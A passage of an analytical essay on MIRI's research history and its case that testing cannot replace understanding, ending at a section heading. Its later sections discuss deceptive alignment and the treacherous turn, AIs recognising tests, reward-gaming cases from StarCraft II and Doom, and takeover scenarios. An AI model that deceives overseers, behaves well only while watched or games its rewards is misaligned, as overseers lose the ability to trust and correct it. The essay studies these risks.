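Computers soon caught up at Go, too. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It combined a search through possible continuations with neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions.

Accounts of Yudkowsky's reaction are second-hand. One LessWrong user recalled hearing from a former MIRI employee that people there had watched the match and that Yudkowsky was surprised. Another seemed to remember him making short public comments at the time. Around the month of the match, Taylor concluded that safety researchers should think more about machine learning, and MIRI announced its machine learning agenda in May. The timing is consistent with the match having prompted both, but none of these people said that it did.

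On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023, Yudkowsky recalled having doubted that deep learning would get from early successes like AlphaGo to general AI. He called this a mistake and said that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen had been closer to the truth. In a TED talk the same year, he guessed that AI smarter than humanity was zero to two breakthroughs away, each about as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

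A stronger claim about these years rests on the recollections of a critic who later asked readers to treat them as unreliable. The critic wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to produce general intelligence. The remark dates from 2015 or 2016 by one account and from around 2017 by another. Others objected that the claim contradicted the 2008 essay with the moon-sized computer. In January 2026 the critic found the old Facebook comments, which included exchanges with Yudkowsky and with Rob Bensinger of MIRI between about 2016 and 2018. The critic then added a correction to the posts, admitting to having misremembered important details.

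So there is no good evidence here that Yudkowsky ever preferred symbolic AI, and he argued against it in 2008 and 2013. He has described his doubts about deep learning himself, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on the Facebook story. Doubting deep learning is easy to confuse with preferring symbolic AI because people often use "symbolic AI" for everything that isn't a neural network, including statistical methods that have little to do with hand-written rules.

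### A bet in two senses

The clearest admission from MIRI's side dates from about 2021, when someone writing on its behalf, apparently Bensinger, answered a critic who thought MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost badly. The writer agreed that MIRI had made a bet, in two different senses.

MIRI's bet against opaque AI was both a forecast and a strategy. Before the deep learning revolution, Yudkowsky had not predicted that neural networks would be a big deal. He expected other approaches, neither connectionist nor symbolic, to reach milestones such as mastering Go. MIRI also thought nobody could align systems of the current kind, so it tried to find an approach that people could align. It expected to fail, but thought the attempt was worthwhile because so much was at stake.

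He accepted that Yudkowsky's forecast had been wrong. But he wrote that to show MIRI had also been wrong about opacity, the critic would have to explain how people could align deep networks. The critic suggested limiting an AI's training environment to control what it could learn, then working out how the human brain produces empathy, copying this and testing the result in simulated worlds. Bensinger, if it was him, replied that with enough time people could probably solve almost any practical problem in computer science, "including robustly aligning deep nets", but he doubted that they could do it in the few years available.

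The account of the failed forecast is more credible than the strategic half of this answer. A MIRI employee has no obvious motive to invent a failed forecast by the institute's founder, and the forecast agrees with what Yudkowsky asked in 2013, when he thought neural networks had "lost". The strategic half is more flattering, dates from after the event, and fits MIRI's plans of 2018 better than its earlier choices. It is also a weaker claim than it first appears, because it allows that people could solve the problem given enough time, and so depends on a forecast of how much time there is.

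Gwern Branwen gave a more generous account in 2023. He said Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work, and objected mainly that they were black boxes that would be extremely hard to make safe. In Branwen's view, Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as did Branwen himself and nearly everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at the subject. In 2008 even the most enthusiastic laboratories had achieved little beyond winning a contest on handwritten digits. Human brains are neural networks, so artificial ones had to work eventually, but this seemed a very long way off. Branwen made an exception for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected human-level AI by the mid-2020s, though partly because of discoveries in neuroscience that turned out not to matter much.

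This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky against the charge that he was unusually blind, but there were some signs. One reader reminded Branwen of a 2007 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Hinton had trained a network to squeeze an image of a handwritten character through a layer of a few dozen units and then reproduce it. Nobody had to label the images, so the network could learn from a great many of them. A second, small network could then identify the characters from those few dozen units. The reader had found this very impressive.

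Calling the mistake one of timing also understates it. If Yudkowsky expected some other method to master Go first, he was wrong about the order in which methods would succeed as well as the date. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", he called neural networks the easier kind to analyse, so their opacity can't have been his main objection there. Branwen's description fits "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" much better.

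### What a wrong forecast changes

The opacity premise doesn't depend on who expected neural networks to be powerful. If anything, Soares's failed prediction supports the premise, because he wrongly expected the builders to understand their systems. Yudkowsky's poor forecast is a reason to be careful about trusting him on other questions about AI, but researchers can check this premise themselves by examining trained networks and trying to explain them.

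For much of the period, MIRI's leading thinker didn't expect powerful neural networks, at least not soon. This weakens the claim, often made by MIRI's defenders, that the organisation saw them coming and deliberately refused to work on them. He may have sincerely believed that they were unsafe, but he gave up very little by avoiding them while he expected another approach to win. That changed once deep learning was clearly ahead, because avoiding it then meant giving up influence over the most likely route to advanced AI.

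Some people at MIRI reply that the choice of method never mattered to the main argument. One employee compared it to playing against a very strong chess program. You will probably guess its moves wrong, but you can still be confident that it will win. Similarly, Yudkowsky could be wrong about neural networks and still be right that any sufficiently capable AI would be hard to align. A critic objected that nobody would believe every imaginable kind of general AI to be so dangerous without some specific assumptions about how the technology works, and that Yudkowsky's assumptions were unclear.

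Even if the reply succeeds, it protects MIRI's warning about AI better than its choice of research, whose value depends on the calendar. Roughly:

value of the research ≈ P(results come in time) × P(developers use them) × safety gained

Opacity affects the last factor, because results that make a system safer are worth more if nobody can align the alternative. The forecast affects the first two, because if neural networks succeed early, theorists have less time and developers have less reason to switch. Yudkowsky had used the history of backpropagation to argue that mathematical progress is slow, which should have made the prospect of early success worrying.

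The critic in the 2021 exchange gave MIRI's research a very small chance of success, but thought at least one team should try it in case the enthusiasts were wrong and deep learning failed. MIRI came to defend the research for the opposite reason, as protection in case neural networks succeeded.

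## Whether the choice followed from the researchers' training

A simpler explanation than any strategy is that MIRI did mathematics because it employed mathematicians. If that is right, the argument about opacity may still be sound, but it isn't why MIRI chose its problems.

If MIRI chose its research for strategic reasons, we would expect it to have decided what needed doing before looking for people who could do it, and to have changed its hiring when those reasons changed. We would expect its leaders to have picked problems to suit the people they had, and topics to have come and gone with particular researchers, if the choice followed from the researchers' skills.

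The mere fact that MIRI employed many mathematicians doesn't help to decide. Evidence supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the one than under the other:

strength of the evidence = P(evidence | strategy first) / P(evidence | skills first)

MIRI would probably have had a team of mathematicians whether it chose agent foundations because of their training or for its stated reasons, so the team's makeup does little to show which explanation is right. Cases in which the staff's skills and MIRI's stated reasons would have led to different research are more useful.

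### Recruiting by workshop

The order of events counts against the simplest version of the skills explanation, that MIRI chose mathematics because its researchers were already trained in it. MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013, and the two researchers who wrote its 2014 agenda joined the staff only afterwards. Yudkowsky was there from the beginning, but he started by designing AI programs. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists his "Coding a Transhuman AI" under 1998.

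MIRI found its mathematicians through research workshops. When it advertised for "math researchers" in 2014, it asked candidates to apply for a workshop instead of the job. Benya Fallenstein had been to four workshops and contributed to several results before MIRI hired her. Soares's training followed from the research programme. He had been a software engineer at Google, worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses in time for the December 2013 workshop, and joined soon afterwards.

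Soares recommended much the same route to other people. In June 2015, a software developer who already knew some machine learning asked him what to study. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, Soares (2015) suggested set theory or type theory (a branch of logic that programmers also use), then a standard AI textbook, then probability, formal logic and causal models. He advised the developer to look for an open problem in MIRI's agenda only after that.

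Soares also had reasons for favoring mathematics that didn't depend on who worked at MIRI. He thought people were bad at steering society decades ahead but surprisingly good at laying the foundations of a new field, as Turing and Church had done for computing and Shannon for information theory. Researchers could also get feedback from proofs before there was any advanced AI to test. For example, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had formally defined a "utility-indifferent" agent, and Fallenstein had found a way to blackmail it. Soares expected computer programming to become much more important once MIRI understood its problems better.

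### The three filters

In the same year, Soares described how MIRI filtered research problems. A problem had to be tractable, meaning the team could do "productive mathematical research" on it straight away. It had to be uncrowded, meaning ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve it. And it had to be critical, meaning people could not safely hand it over to a machine until they had solved it themselves.

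The tractability filter supports the skills explanation, because which problems are tractable depends on who works on them. MIRI had few researchers and selected them for their skills in mathematics and computer science. A problem that required a year of experiments on neural networks would have failed this filter, however important it was. But someone with no attachment to mathematics could have applied the other two filters, and deep learning was already crowded.

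MIRI's hiring was also less narrow than it sounds. Soares contrasted mathematics and computer science with skill in forecasting and politics, not with machine learning. A critic who commented on his post even assumed that MIRI had hired Jessica Taylor for her knowledge of probabilistic programming, a way of writing statistical models as computer programs.

### The conversation of January 2014

The best evidence that MIRI chose problems to suit its researchers comes from its director, Muehlhauser. On 21 January 2014, Steinhardt and Muehlhauser (2014) discussed how MIRI could interest academic researchers in its work. Steinhardt thought the main obstacle was cultural distance. He would have talked about software errors in the autonomous systems people increasingly rely on, a case that doesn't require belief in superintelligence. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar case, but some people worried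 that it would attract work of very little value.

Muehlhauser then said that program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet an exact specification, might be even more likely to be useful than MIRI's decision theory. He wasn't sure, but Steinhardt had the same intuition. Muehlhauser imagined an AI that used whatever worked for vision and movement, with a fairly small core that people had proved correct. Engineers had already proved the correctness of seL4, the central part of an operating system. Yet he expected MIRI to specialise in topics such as how a system should reason about itself, "in part due to comparative advantage". He also thought Steinhardt's approach might not get researchers to work on what Yudkowsky considered useful.

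Muehlhauser suspected that program synthesis might be more valuable, but he still expected MIRI to concentrate on what it was good at. Program synthesis is no closer to deep learning than decision theory is, so his remarks help explain why MIRI chose one kind of formal work over another, but much less why it stayed away from neural networks.

Steinhardt didn't think decision theory was likely to be relevant, so he didn't know how to convince AI researchers that it was. He would have encouraged people to turn intuitively desirable properties into formal specifications, and he thought better tools for interpreting machine learning could help with safety.

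Muehlhauser had also learned from the workshops that people who treated MIRI's problems as interesting puzzles could work all day on something that looked relevant and produce nothing of use for Friendly AI. Those who contributed most asked how an AI would use the answer. MIRI therefore needed people who cared about its purpose as well as people who could do the mathematics.

### Researchers who knew machine learning

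According to MIRI's *Our Team* and its hiring announcements of 2015 and 2017, its main researchers came from these backgrounds:

| Researcher | Background | Work at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | Mathematics degree | Logical uncertainty, self-reference in theorem provers |
| Nate Soares | Software engineering at Google | The 2014 agenda, then leading MIRI |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Mathematics doctorate, applied machine learning in industry | MIRI's open problems, then the machine learning agenda |
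| Jessica Taylor | Master's degree, with machine learning and probabilistic programming | Learning human preferences, limited optimisation, then the machine learning agenda |
| Scott Garrabrant | Mathematics doctorate | Logical uncertainty |
| Sam Eisenstat | Pure mathematics, deep learning at Google | Logical uncertainty, decision theory |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Software engineering at Google, with some machine learning | Logical uncertainty, reflective agents |
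| Abram Demski | Doctoral research in computer science | Formal theories of rationality |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Mathematics degree, doctoral study in logic | Logical uncertainty, rational agency |

Four of these nine people knew some machine learning. When Taylor joined in August 2015, she and LaVictoire made up half of the core research team MIRI announced in *Final fundraiser day*. So MIRI's reason for avoiding neural networks was not that nobody there understood them.

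Taylor's early work was close to her training. MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists a grant of $227,212 for Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford, to work with Taylor on algorithms that learn human preferences from people's behaviour, even when it is irrational. The same newsletter lists a smaller grant for Fallenstein and the logician Ramana Kumar to study self-reference in proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs. That project was also close to what Fallenstein already knew. But Taylor worked on theory too. In November MIRI announced her paper on quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the better actions instead of always taking the one that scores highest.

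In 2016 Taylor and LaVictoire helped start the machine learning agenda, which fits the skills explanation. Eisenstat and Herreshoff fit it less well. Eisenstat had worked on the automatic construction of deep learning models, but when MIRI hired him in 2017 he was working on the foundations of reasoning. Herreshoff had picked up machine learning during five years at Google, and his interests were also in logic. According to MIRI (2017), he had already attended its first workshop, with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and the mathematician Mihály Bárász.

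Christiano had worked on MIRI's kind of mathematics, but his own research agenda was about aligning systems that learn, and by 2018 he was at OpenAI. Evidently, researchers with mathematical ability didn't have to spend their careers on agent foundations.

What happened when Taylor and LaVictoire left is harder to explain by strategy. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that research priorities had shifted somewhat, "reflecting" their departure and the arrival of Herreshoff, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Demski. MIRI had meant the machine learning agenda for the pessimistic case in which general AI came soon, and its leaders had since grown more worried about that case. On strategic grounds, one would expect them to look for replacements.

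MIRI could have afforded to keep working on these problems. Its *2017 in review* (2018) puts that year's donations at $5.8 million and its spending at just under $2.1 million, and gives the departures as the largest reason it spent less than planned. MIRI still considered the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other work. That judgement may have been sound, but it may also mean that the remaining staff didn't know how to make progress on the problems.

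MIRI tried to keep up with machine learning. Its *ML Living Library Opening* advertised for someone to read every interesting-looking paper in the field and tell the researchers about new techniques. The job shows that MIRI was still interested in machine learning, though an organisation full of specialists in the field would have needed such a person less.

### Engineers who wrote Haskell

MIRI recruited more widely for the programme it started in 2017. Nate Soares explained in 2018 that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". It now believed it could also make good use of excellent engineers, and no longer required an extremely close fit in research taste. Candidates didn't need a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning.

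This looks like a change in strategy followed by a change in hiring. MIRI no longer expected to run out of important work for skilled researchers and engineers, and in December 2017 it announced a plan to double its research team over the next two years (MIRI 2017). A note from the same month in MIRI's *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* shifted the emphasis from interns to skilled engineers who could work full-time.

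However, the new engineers were to write much of their code in Haskell, a language whose programs look a lot like mathematical functions, and to think about it in terms of type theory. MIRI already had this interest in 2016, when *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* advertised for someone to build theorem provers that could reason about systems like themselves. Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares came up with the ideas behind the new programme, and Soares warned that anyone who wasn't excited by MIRI's earlier theory probably wouldn't like the new work either. One of the first engineers, Jesse Liptrap, had a doctorate in mathematics and had regularly donated to MIRI.

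All this is consistent with MIRI's leaders having looked for a strategy that suited them. Hiring Haskell programmers doesn't prove it, though, because a team that wanted to replace gradient descent had little reason to hire specialists in it. Funding also complicates the comparison. Soares wrote that MIRI could now afford to attack the problem from new directions, so the hiring might have come earlier if the donations had.

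### The end of the agent foundations team

The clearest case of MIRI putting strategy ahead of its researchers' skills came much later, after it turned to policy and public communication in 2023. It hired Lisa Thiergart, who had worked in machine learning research, to manage its research, and later advertised in *Technical Governance Researcher* for people to study the technical side of AI governance. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that it was parting ways with its agent foundations researchers. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the change of strategy had eliminated the team and that he had been out of work for over a month.

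If MIRI had always chosen its work to suit its staff, it would have found something for its best-known theorists to do, but it didn't. One newsletter reader thought it should have, arguing that if governments did halt AI development, somebody would need to use the extra time to solve the problems these theorists had been working on. But this happened ten years after the first agenda and under a different chief executive, so it is weak evidence about 2014.

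### Why both explanations can be true

Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 love mathematical logic, and that 100 find MIRI's arguments about AI convincing. If the two traits are unrelated, about ten people have both. If MIRI hires only from those ten, everyone there will love logic and accept its strategy, even though the traits are unrelated in the larger group. You therefore can't tell from the staff alone whether their interest in logic led them to accept the strategy, or the other way around.

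MIRI's workshops probably had an effect like this. The people who came had to enjoy the problems and care about why MIRI posed them. Those MIRI hired then ran the next workshops, evaluated the visitors and picked further problems. Sincere reasons and suitable skills would have reinforced each other, and after a few years even the researchers might have struggled to say which mattered more.

Comparative advantage makes it even harder to separate strategy from training, because it is a strategic reason for doing whatever your staff do best. MIRI cited this reason in 2013, before it hired most of these people. Most likely, MIRI's leaders chose theory deliberately, and the abilities and tastes of the people who joined later influenced which theory they worked on and how readily they gave it up. Even so, that would not establish that the leaders chose theory because neural networks were opaque.

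Records of the people and projects that MIRI turned away would help distinguish between the explanations. They might show whether MIRI made offers to any talented deep learning researchers who shared its worries and wanted to work on interpretability, and if not, why. It would also help to know whether anyone suggested replacing Taylor and LaVictoire in 2017. If MIRI's leaders decided against it because they thought learned systems were too opaque to align, that would support the strategy explanation, but if the reason was that nobody left at MIRI wanted to supervise the work, that would support the other explanation.

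## Why testing was held to be no substitute for understanding

An obvious alternative to MIRI's theoretical research was to build the AI, test it and fix what went wrong. Engineers have made many useful things this way without fully understanding them. In MIRI's 2015 fundraising post, Soares called extensive testing essential for smarter-than-human AI, but he thought developers would also need to know how their system searched for solutions and why they should expect it to find only acceptable ones.

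The argument against relying on tests developed over about ten years. It has five steps.

1. Training adjusts a system according to what it does on the training data, whatever its reasons for doing it.
2. Many different goals would lead to the same behaviour on that data, so good behaviour doesn't show which goal the system has acquired.
3. A capable system meets situations that nobody tested, partly because its own abilities give it new things to do.
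4. It may recognise a test, and behave well only while the test lasts.
5. Once it is powerful enough, a single failure could be irreversible, and nobody would get the chance to learn from it.

Much of this also applies to systems that people can read. Developers train small decision trees by checking only their outputs, too. Such a tree will also meet cases outside its data and could do permanent damage if someone connected it to a nuclear arsenal. But a person can at least trace what the tree would do in a new case. Opacity matters most when a system has hidden goals or can recognise that it is being tested. If people could read a system's goals, they could reject the bad ones without waiting for it to misbehave, and the system would gain nothing by behaving differently during tests.

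### The evolved radio

Soares illustrated the danger with an electronics experiment. In 2002 Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, described Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor. Layzell wanted to do without one, so he gave a computer ten transistors on a board of programmable switches and let it find a circuit by random variation and selection. The computer wired up each candidate, took twenty readings over two milliseconds and calculated a score. For any signal above 60 cycles per second, this was:

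score = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the twenty readings, and *k* is a constant. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second. The ratio is 1 when the frequency is perfectly steady, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. Layzell included *a*, which rewards a strong output even if it is only noise, because evolution had made no progress without it.

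Some circuits scored highly without being proper oscillators. On an oscilloscope, their signals were weak and the frequency jumped about. They were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. The radio signal was steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

Soares took this to show that a powerful search can reach its goal by a route nobody anticipated. If the researchers had tested their method on a simulated board with only the features they thought relevant, no amount of testing would have revealed the problem, because the simulated tracks would not have picked up radio waves.

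The original paper supports Soares's argument a little less well than his account of it does. He wrote that the circuit avoided the board's built-in capacitors, but Layzell had deliberately not supplied any. More importantly, the researchers easily detected the radios with an oscilloscope, which is just a better test than the score.

The experiment's successes illustrate Soares's point better. Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency, but Bird and Layzell found it hard to say how they worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. They also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected, but the simulated versions didn't oscillate. Some of the real circuits, which had been working well, stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. These circuits had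 passed their tests, and most people would not have thought to test whether they depended on a nearby soldering iron.

A mathematical proof might not have helped, though, because an engineer who hadn't thought of the soldering iron would have left it out of the assumptions. Bird and Layzell also pointed out that restricting evolution to conventional parts and roles would make the circuits easier to understand, but would exclude the unusual designs that made the method interesting.

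Soares admitted in the comments that he cited this experiment so often because it was the first that came to mind. There are plenty of others. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems surprising the people who built them. In one, programs trained to command small armies in the game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area in which the researchers' software controlled them. The game's own AI, which was fairly competent, then took over and won the battle, so the programs' scores rose as if they were learning to fight.

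A collection of anecdotes can't show how common such failures are. This case is good evidence that training finds unexpected solutions, but the researchers noticed the problem as soon as they watched the programs play, and they fixed it by changing the rules at the boundary.

### What ten thousand tests can show

It is possible to calculate how much a clean test record is worth. Suppose that a system fails with some unknown probability *p* each time someone uses it, that the tests are independent, and that they resemble later use. The chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

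(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000

A program that fails more than 3 times in 10,000 uses, on average, has less than a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row. Statisticians therefore call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after such a run. That bound still allows as many as 300,000 failures in a billion uses, which may be fine for a program that recommends films. To lower it to one expected failure in a billion uses, developers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

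The calculation assumes that the future resembles the tests. Now suppose that one use in a thousand is of a kind that never came up in testing. The system could fail every time in such cases without contradicting any of the results, so the upper limit becomes:

0.999 × 0.0003 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0013

That is about 1.3 million failures in a billion uses. If a larger share of uses is new, the tests soon put almost no useful limit on the number of failures.

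All of this applies to transparent systems as well as opaque ones, but understanding a system can make up for a short test record. A civil engineer doesn't need to send a billion lorries over a bridge, because she knows how steel carries a load and can work out what a heavier lorry would do.

One commenter on Soares's post thought formal guarantees for learning systems should be quite achievable. The commenter had in mind "probably approximately correct" learning, a theory of how many examples a program needs so that, with high probability, it makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases. Another reader replied that extending this theory to something as complicated as general AI was still an open research problem. The standard theory also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, so distribution shift would remain a problem even if the research succeeded.

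### Goals that fit the same behaviour

The formulas f(x) = x and g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) give the same answers at 0, 1 and 2, but at 10 the first gives 10 and the second gives 730. Anyone who can read the formulas can see that they differ, but nobody could tell from the first three results alone. The weights of a neural network amount to a formula that nobody can read, which makes this ordinary difficulty in learning more dangerous.

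Evan Hubinger, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and three co-authors applied this idea to goals in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They used the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself searches for actions that do well by some objective. Developers select the network according to their own objective, but the network might pursue a different one that happened to lead to the same actions during training. So even if developers could write down exactly what they wanted, they would still have to get the network to pursue it, a problem the paper calls inner alignment.

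Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for this is human evolution. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he pointed out that natural selection shaped people only to pass on their genes, and that they then invented contraception. He concluded that training a system very hard on an exact objective doesn't make it keep pursuing that objective in new circumstances. The same idea is central to his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that developers grow AIs instead of designing them, so they can't choose what the AIs will want and may get strange preferences only loosely related to the training.

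Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, thought the comparison with evolution was badly misleading. Evolution works on the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, and has very little direct influence on what any particular person learns. Gradient descent works on the weights, where the network stores its knowledge and habits, so developers can shape an AI's values much more directly than evolution shaped ours.

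Pope explained the difference with ice cream, which Yudkowsky uses as an example of minds shaped in one environment behaving unexpectedly in another. Pope argued that nobody is born wanting ice cream. People eat some, their brains reward them, and they learn to want more. Each person's tastes are trained in the modern environment, so on this account it isn't surprising that people like what that environment rewards. Pope's lesson for developers was not to reward an AI for doing bad things. Pope also expected AIs to resemble people more than Yudkowsky did, because they learn mostly from human writing, which is full of examples of people acting on human values.

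Pope seems right that contraception and ice cream are weak evidence of how often a neural network will acquire the wrong goal. That weakens Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't establish that training produces the right goal. Pope's remedy also assumes that developers can recognise bad actions. Yudkowsky had argued that people who rate an AI's answers make predictable mistakes, and that an AI trained on their ratings will learn those mistakes along with their preferences. Pope granted that avoiding bad rewards isn't easy, since developers often train a second network to assign the rewards and don't know exactly which behaviour it scores highly.

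He also noted that gradient descent strongly prefers simple solutions. This is encouraging for the two formulas, where the simpler one is also the natural one, but less so if the unwanted goal is the simpler one. The goal "say what the rater likes to hear", for example, may well be simpler than "tell the truth".

### Cannell's simulated worlds

Jacob Cannell thought developers could test dangerous situations too, if they built them artificially. In his 2015 exchange with Soares and others on MIRI's post, he proposed raising childlike AIs in simulated worlds, where they would not know that anyone had made them. Developers would control what the AIs knew, and he thought a million AIs with the knowledge of the ancient Greeks would not be very dangerous. The simulations could also run faster than real time. He saw an early example in DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which was trained inside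 the games and never learned what it was.

Cannell didn't promise certainty, and he asked whether anybody could guarantee the safety of future human populations. He wanted to measure how traits such as altruism changed as AIs became more capable. He wrote that experiment is "simply the best that we can do" where formal analysis doesn't work.

The other commenters replied that results from small systems might not carry over to large ones. One of them imagined an AI that wants to collect stamps. While it is childlike, it can only buy them. When it is as clever as a person, it can also get a job, steal money or buy a printing press. A superintelligent version might take over the world and turn it into stamps. Many different preferences lead to good behaviour when an AI has few options, so watching it then reveals little about what it would do with many.

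Cannell answered that developers could make the simulations rich enough to cover everything the AI could do, and gave self-driving cars as an example. The commenter agreed about cars but not about superintelligence. A simple driving program that encounters something its simulator left out treats it as the nearest match from its training and carries on. A smarter AI would work out what the new thing was, and might change its plans completely.

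Commenters also raised what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn. While an AI depends on people, pleasing them serves almost any goal it might have, because they will delete it if it disappoints them. If a misaligned AI would pass tests as surely as an aligned one, passing 10,000 of them doesn't change the odds that the AI is aligned. The 3 in 10,000 calculation no longer applies, because the tests were never a fair sample of the AI's later behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives three conditions for this kind of deception: the system must care about what happens beyond the current round of training, understand that training is selecting it for its behaviour, and expect the threat of modification to pass eventually.

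Cannell's simulations were a good answer to this worry in principle, because an AI that doesn't know it has makers has no reason to impress them. But AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of internet text, much of it about computers, AI and the people who build it. Yudkowsky mentioned this in his 2022 list as a reason to expect a powerful AI to work out its own situation.

Another weakness of simulations is that an AI might do well in one because it has learned the simulation's flaws. Dharna and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. At first the player found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing and put out fireballs as they began to form. This exploited errors in the imitation and was useless in the real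 game.

Developers can at least test whether a system is able to tell a staged situation from a real one, as they would test any other skill, but they would have to be confident that it was really trying. If the test shows that the system can tell the difference, they still need a way to build a staged situation that it would mistake for a real one.

### Failure without a second try

In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky said he would settle for a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he was not asking for proof or perfection. He also thought that people could solve the alignment problem in about a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, as scientists usually do. He argued that they can learn a good deal from weaker systems, but they cannot learn from a failure that kills everyone. They therefore have to train the AI while it is too weak to be dangerous,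 and what they teach it must still hold when it becomes much more powerful. Yudkowsky expected other developers to catch up within a couple of years, so a careful developer could not simply stop at the weak system.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book describes this as the gap between before and after. Engineers can experiment on an AI before it is able to kill everyone, but their methods have to work once it is able to. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test freely on the ground but can't repair after launch.

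Rohin Shah expected developers to get more useful warnings. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* in August 2019, he gave a very rough 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry about the long-term future. He thought AI would improve gradually and fail in small ways before it could fail catastrophically, and that researchers would investigate the small failures and fix their causes. He could hardly imagine an AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and said he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier AI in a less harmful deception.

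Shah knew that others expected developers to patch the visible symptom and release the system again, but he offered fairness as a counterexample. When people noticed that AI systems were treating some groups unfairly, a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that researchers respond to problems, but not that they would find the cause in time if waiting were fatal.

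One of the main points of disagreement is how much time researchers would have for testing. In December 2021 Paul Christiano told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that he expected one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human work obsolete. He guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month. If it takes six months to notice a serious failure, find the cause and test a remedy, five years allows ten attempts and one year allows two, but a month is too short for one. Pope also expected smooth progress, and observed that successful improvements in AI had generally been compatible with existing alignment methods.

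But more time doesn't remove the first dangerous moment. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first try that really matters, but he disagreed that they could learn little about it from earlier experiments and failures.

A failure could also be irreversible even without a sudden leap in capability, although a leap would make things worse. Christiano told Filan that the world might go wrong gradually as people handed more work to AI systems. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing happen and can never find out whom to blame. By the time people were sure something was wrong, there might be ten AI workers for every human, AI systems might be running most of the important armies, and people might have no practical alternative to relying on AI.

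Yudkowsky and his critics also disagree about whether early failures resemble late ones. He argued that some problems appear only in very capable systems. An AI can't seriously consider overpowering its makers until it has a real chance of succeeding. Developers could train the AI to refuse in a toy version of that choice, but he expected this patch to break once the AI became much more intelligent. Shah's view implies that AIs will start trying to deceive people while they are still bad at it, and experiments on current models provide some evidence on this. His view is plausible for systems that improve gradually, since there is no obvious reason why their first attempt at deception should be perfect.

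Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, suggested that people might not have to solve the hardest version of the problem by themselves. In September 2021, he and Yudkowsky discussed whether AIs could become very good at science without becoming much inclined to pursue their own goals. Ngo noted that GPT-3 could do various reasoning tasks without being very goal-directed. If this continued for long enough, such AIs could help align their more dangerous successors.

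Yudkowsky replied that these abilities were harder to separate than they looked, just as nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. He allowed that a program might prove an important theorem by combining a huge number of shallow patterns, without deeper understanding. But he thought an AI doing alignment research would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, two of the most dangerous abilities to give it.

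Trial and error can also mislead developers even if capability grows slowly and weak AIs do show their faults. If developers catch an AI in a clumsy lie, train it not to lie and never catch it again, they may have made it honest or taught it to lie only when nobody can tell. Its behaviour in tests could be the same either way. Shah hoped that people would increasingly be able to look inside and check, because he expected more capable AIs to use concepts closer to human ones. Yudkowsky warned that if developers also train the AI against the tools they use to look inside, they will partly be training it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

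## How training and testing have fared on real models

Developers have now spent several years aligning neural networks in the way MIRI distrusted, which is to train a model, look for bad behaviour and train it again. The results are easy to misread, because Yudkowsky never denied that training could remove a fault from the cases developers check. He and his critics disagree about the other cases. Pope thought training could shape a model's values fairly directly, and Shah expected that early failures would be visible and that researchers would fix their causes.

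No developer has yet tested a system that far exceeds human ability in every area, so the results can't show what happens when a single failure is irreversible. They do provide evidence about whether good behaviour carries over to new situations and whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Learning from human comparisons

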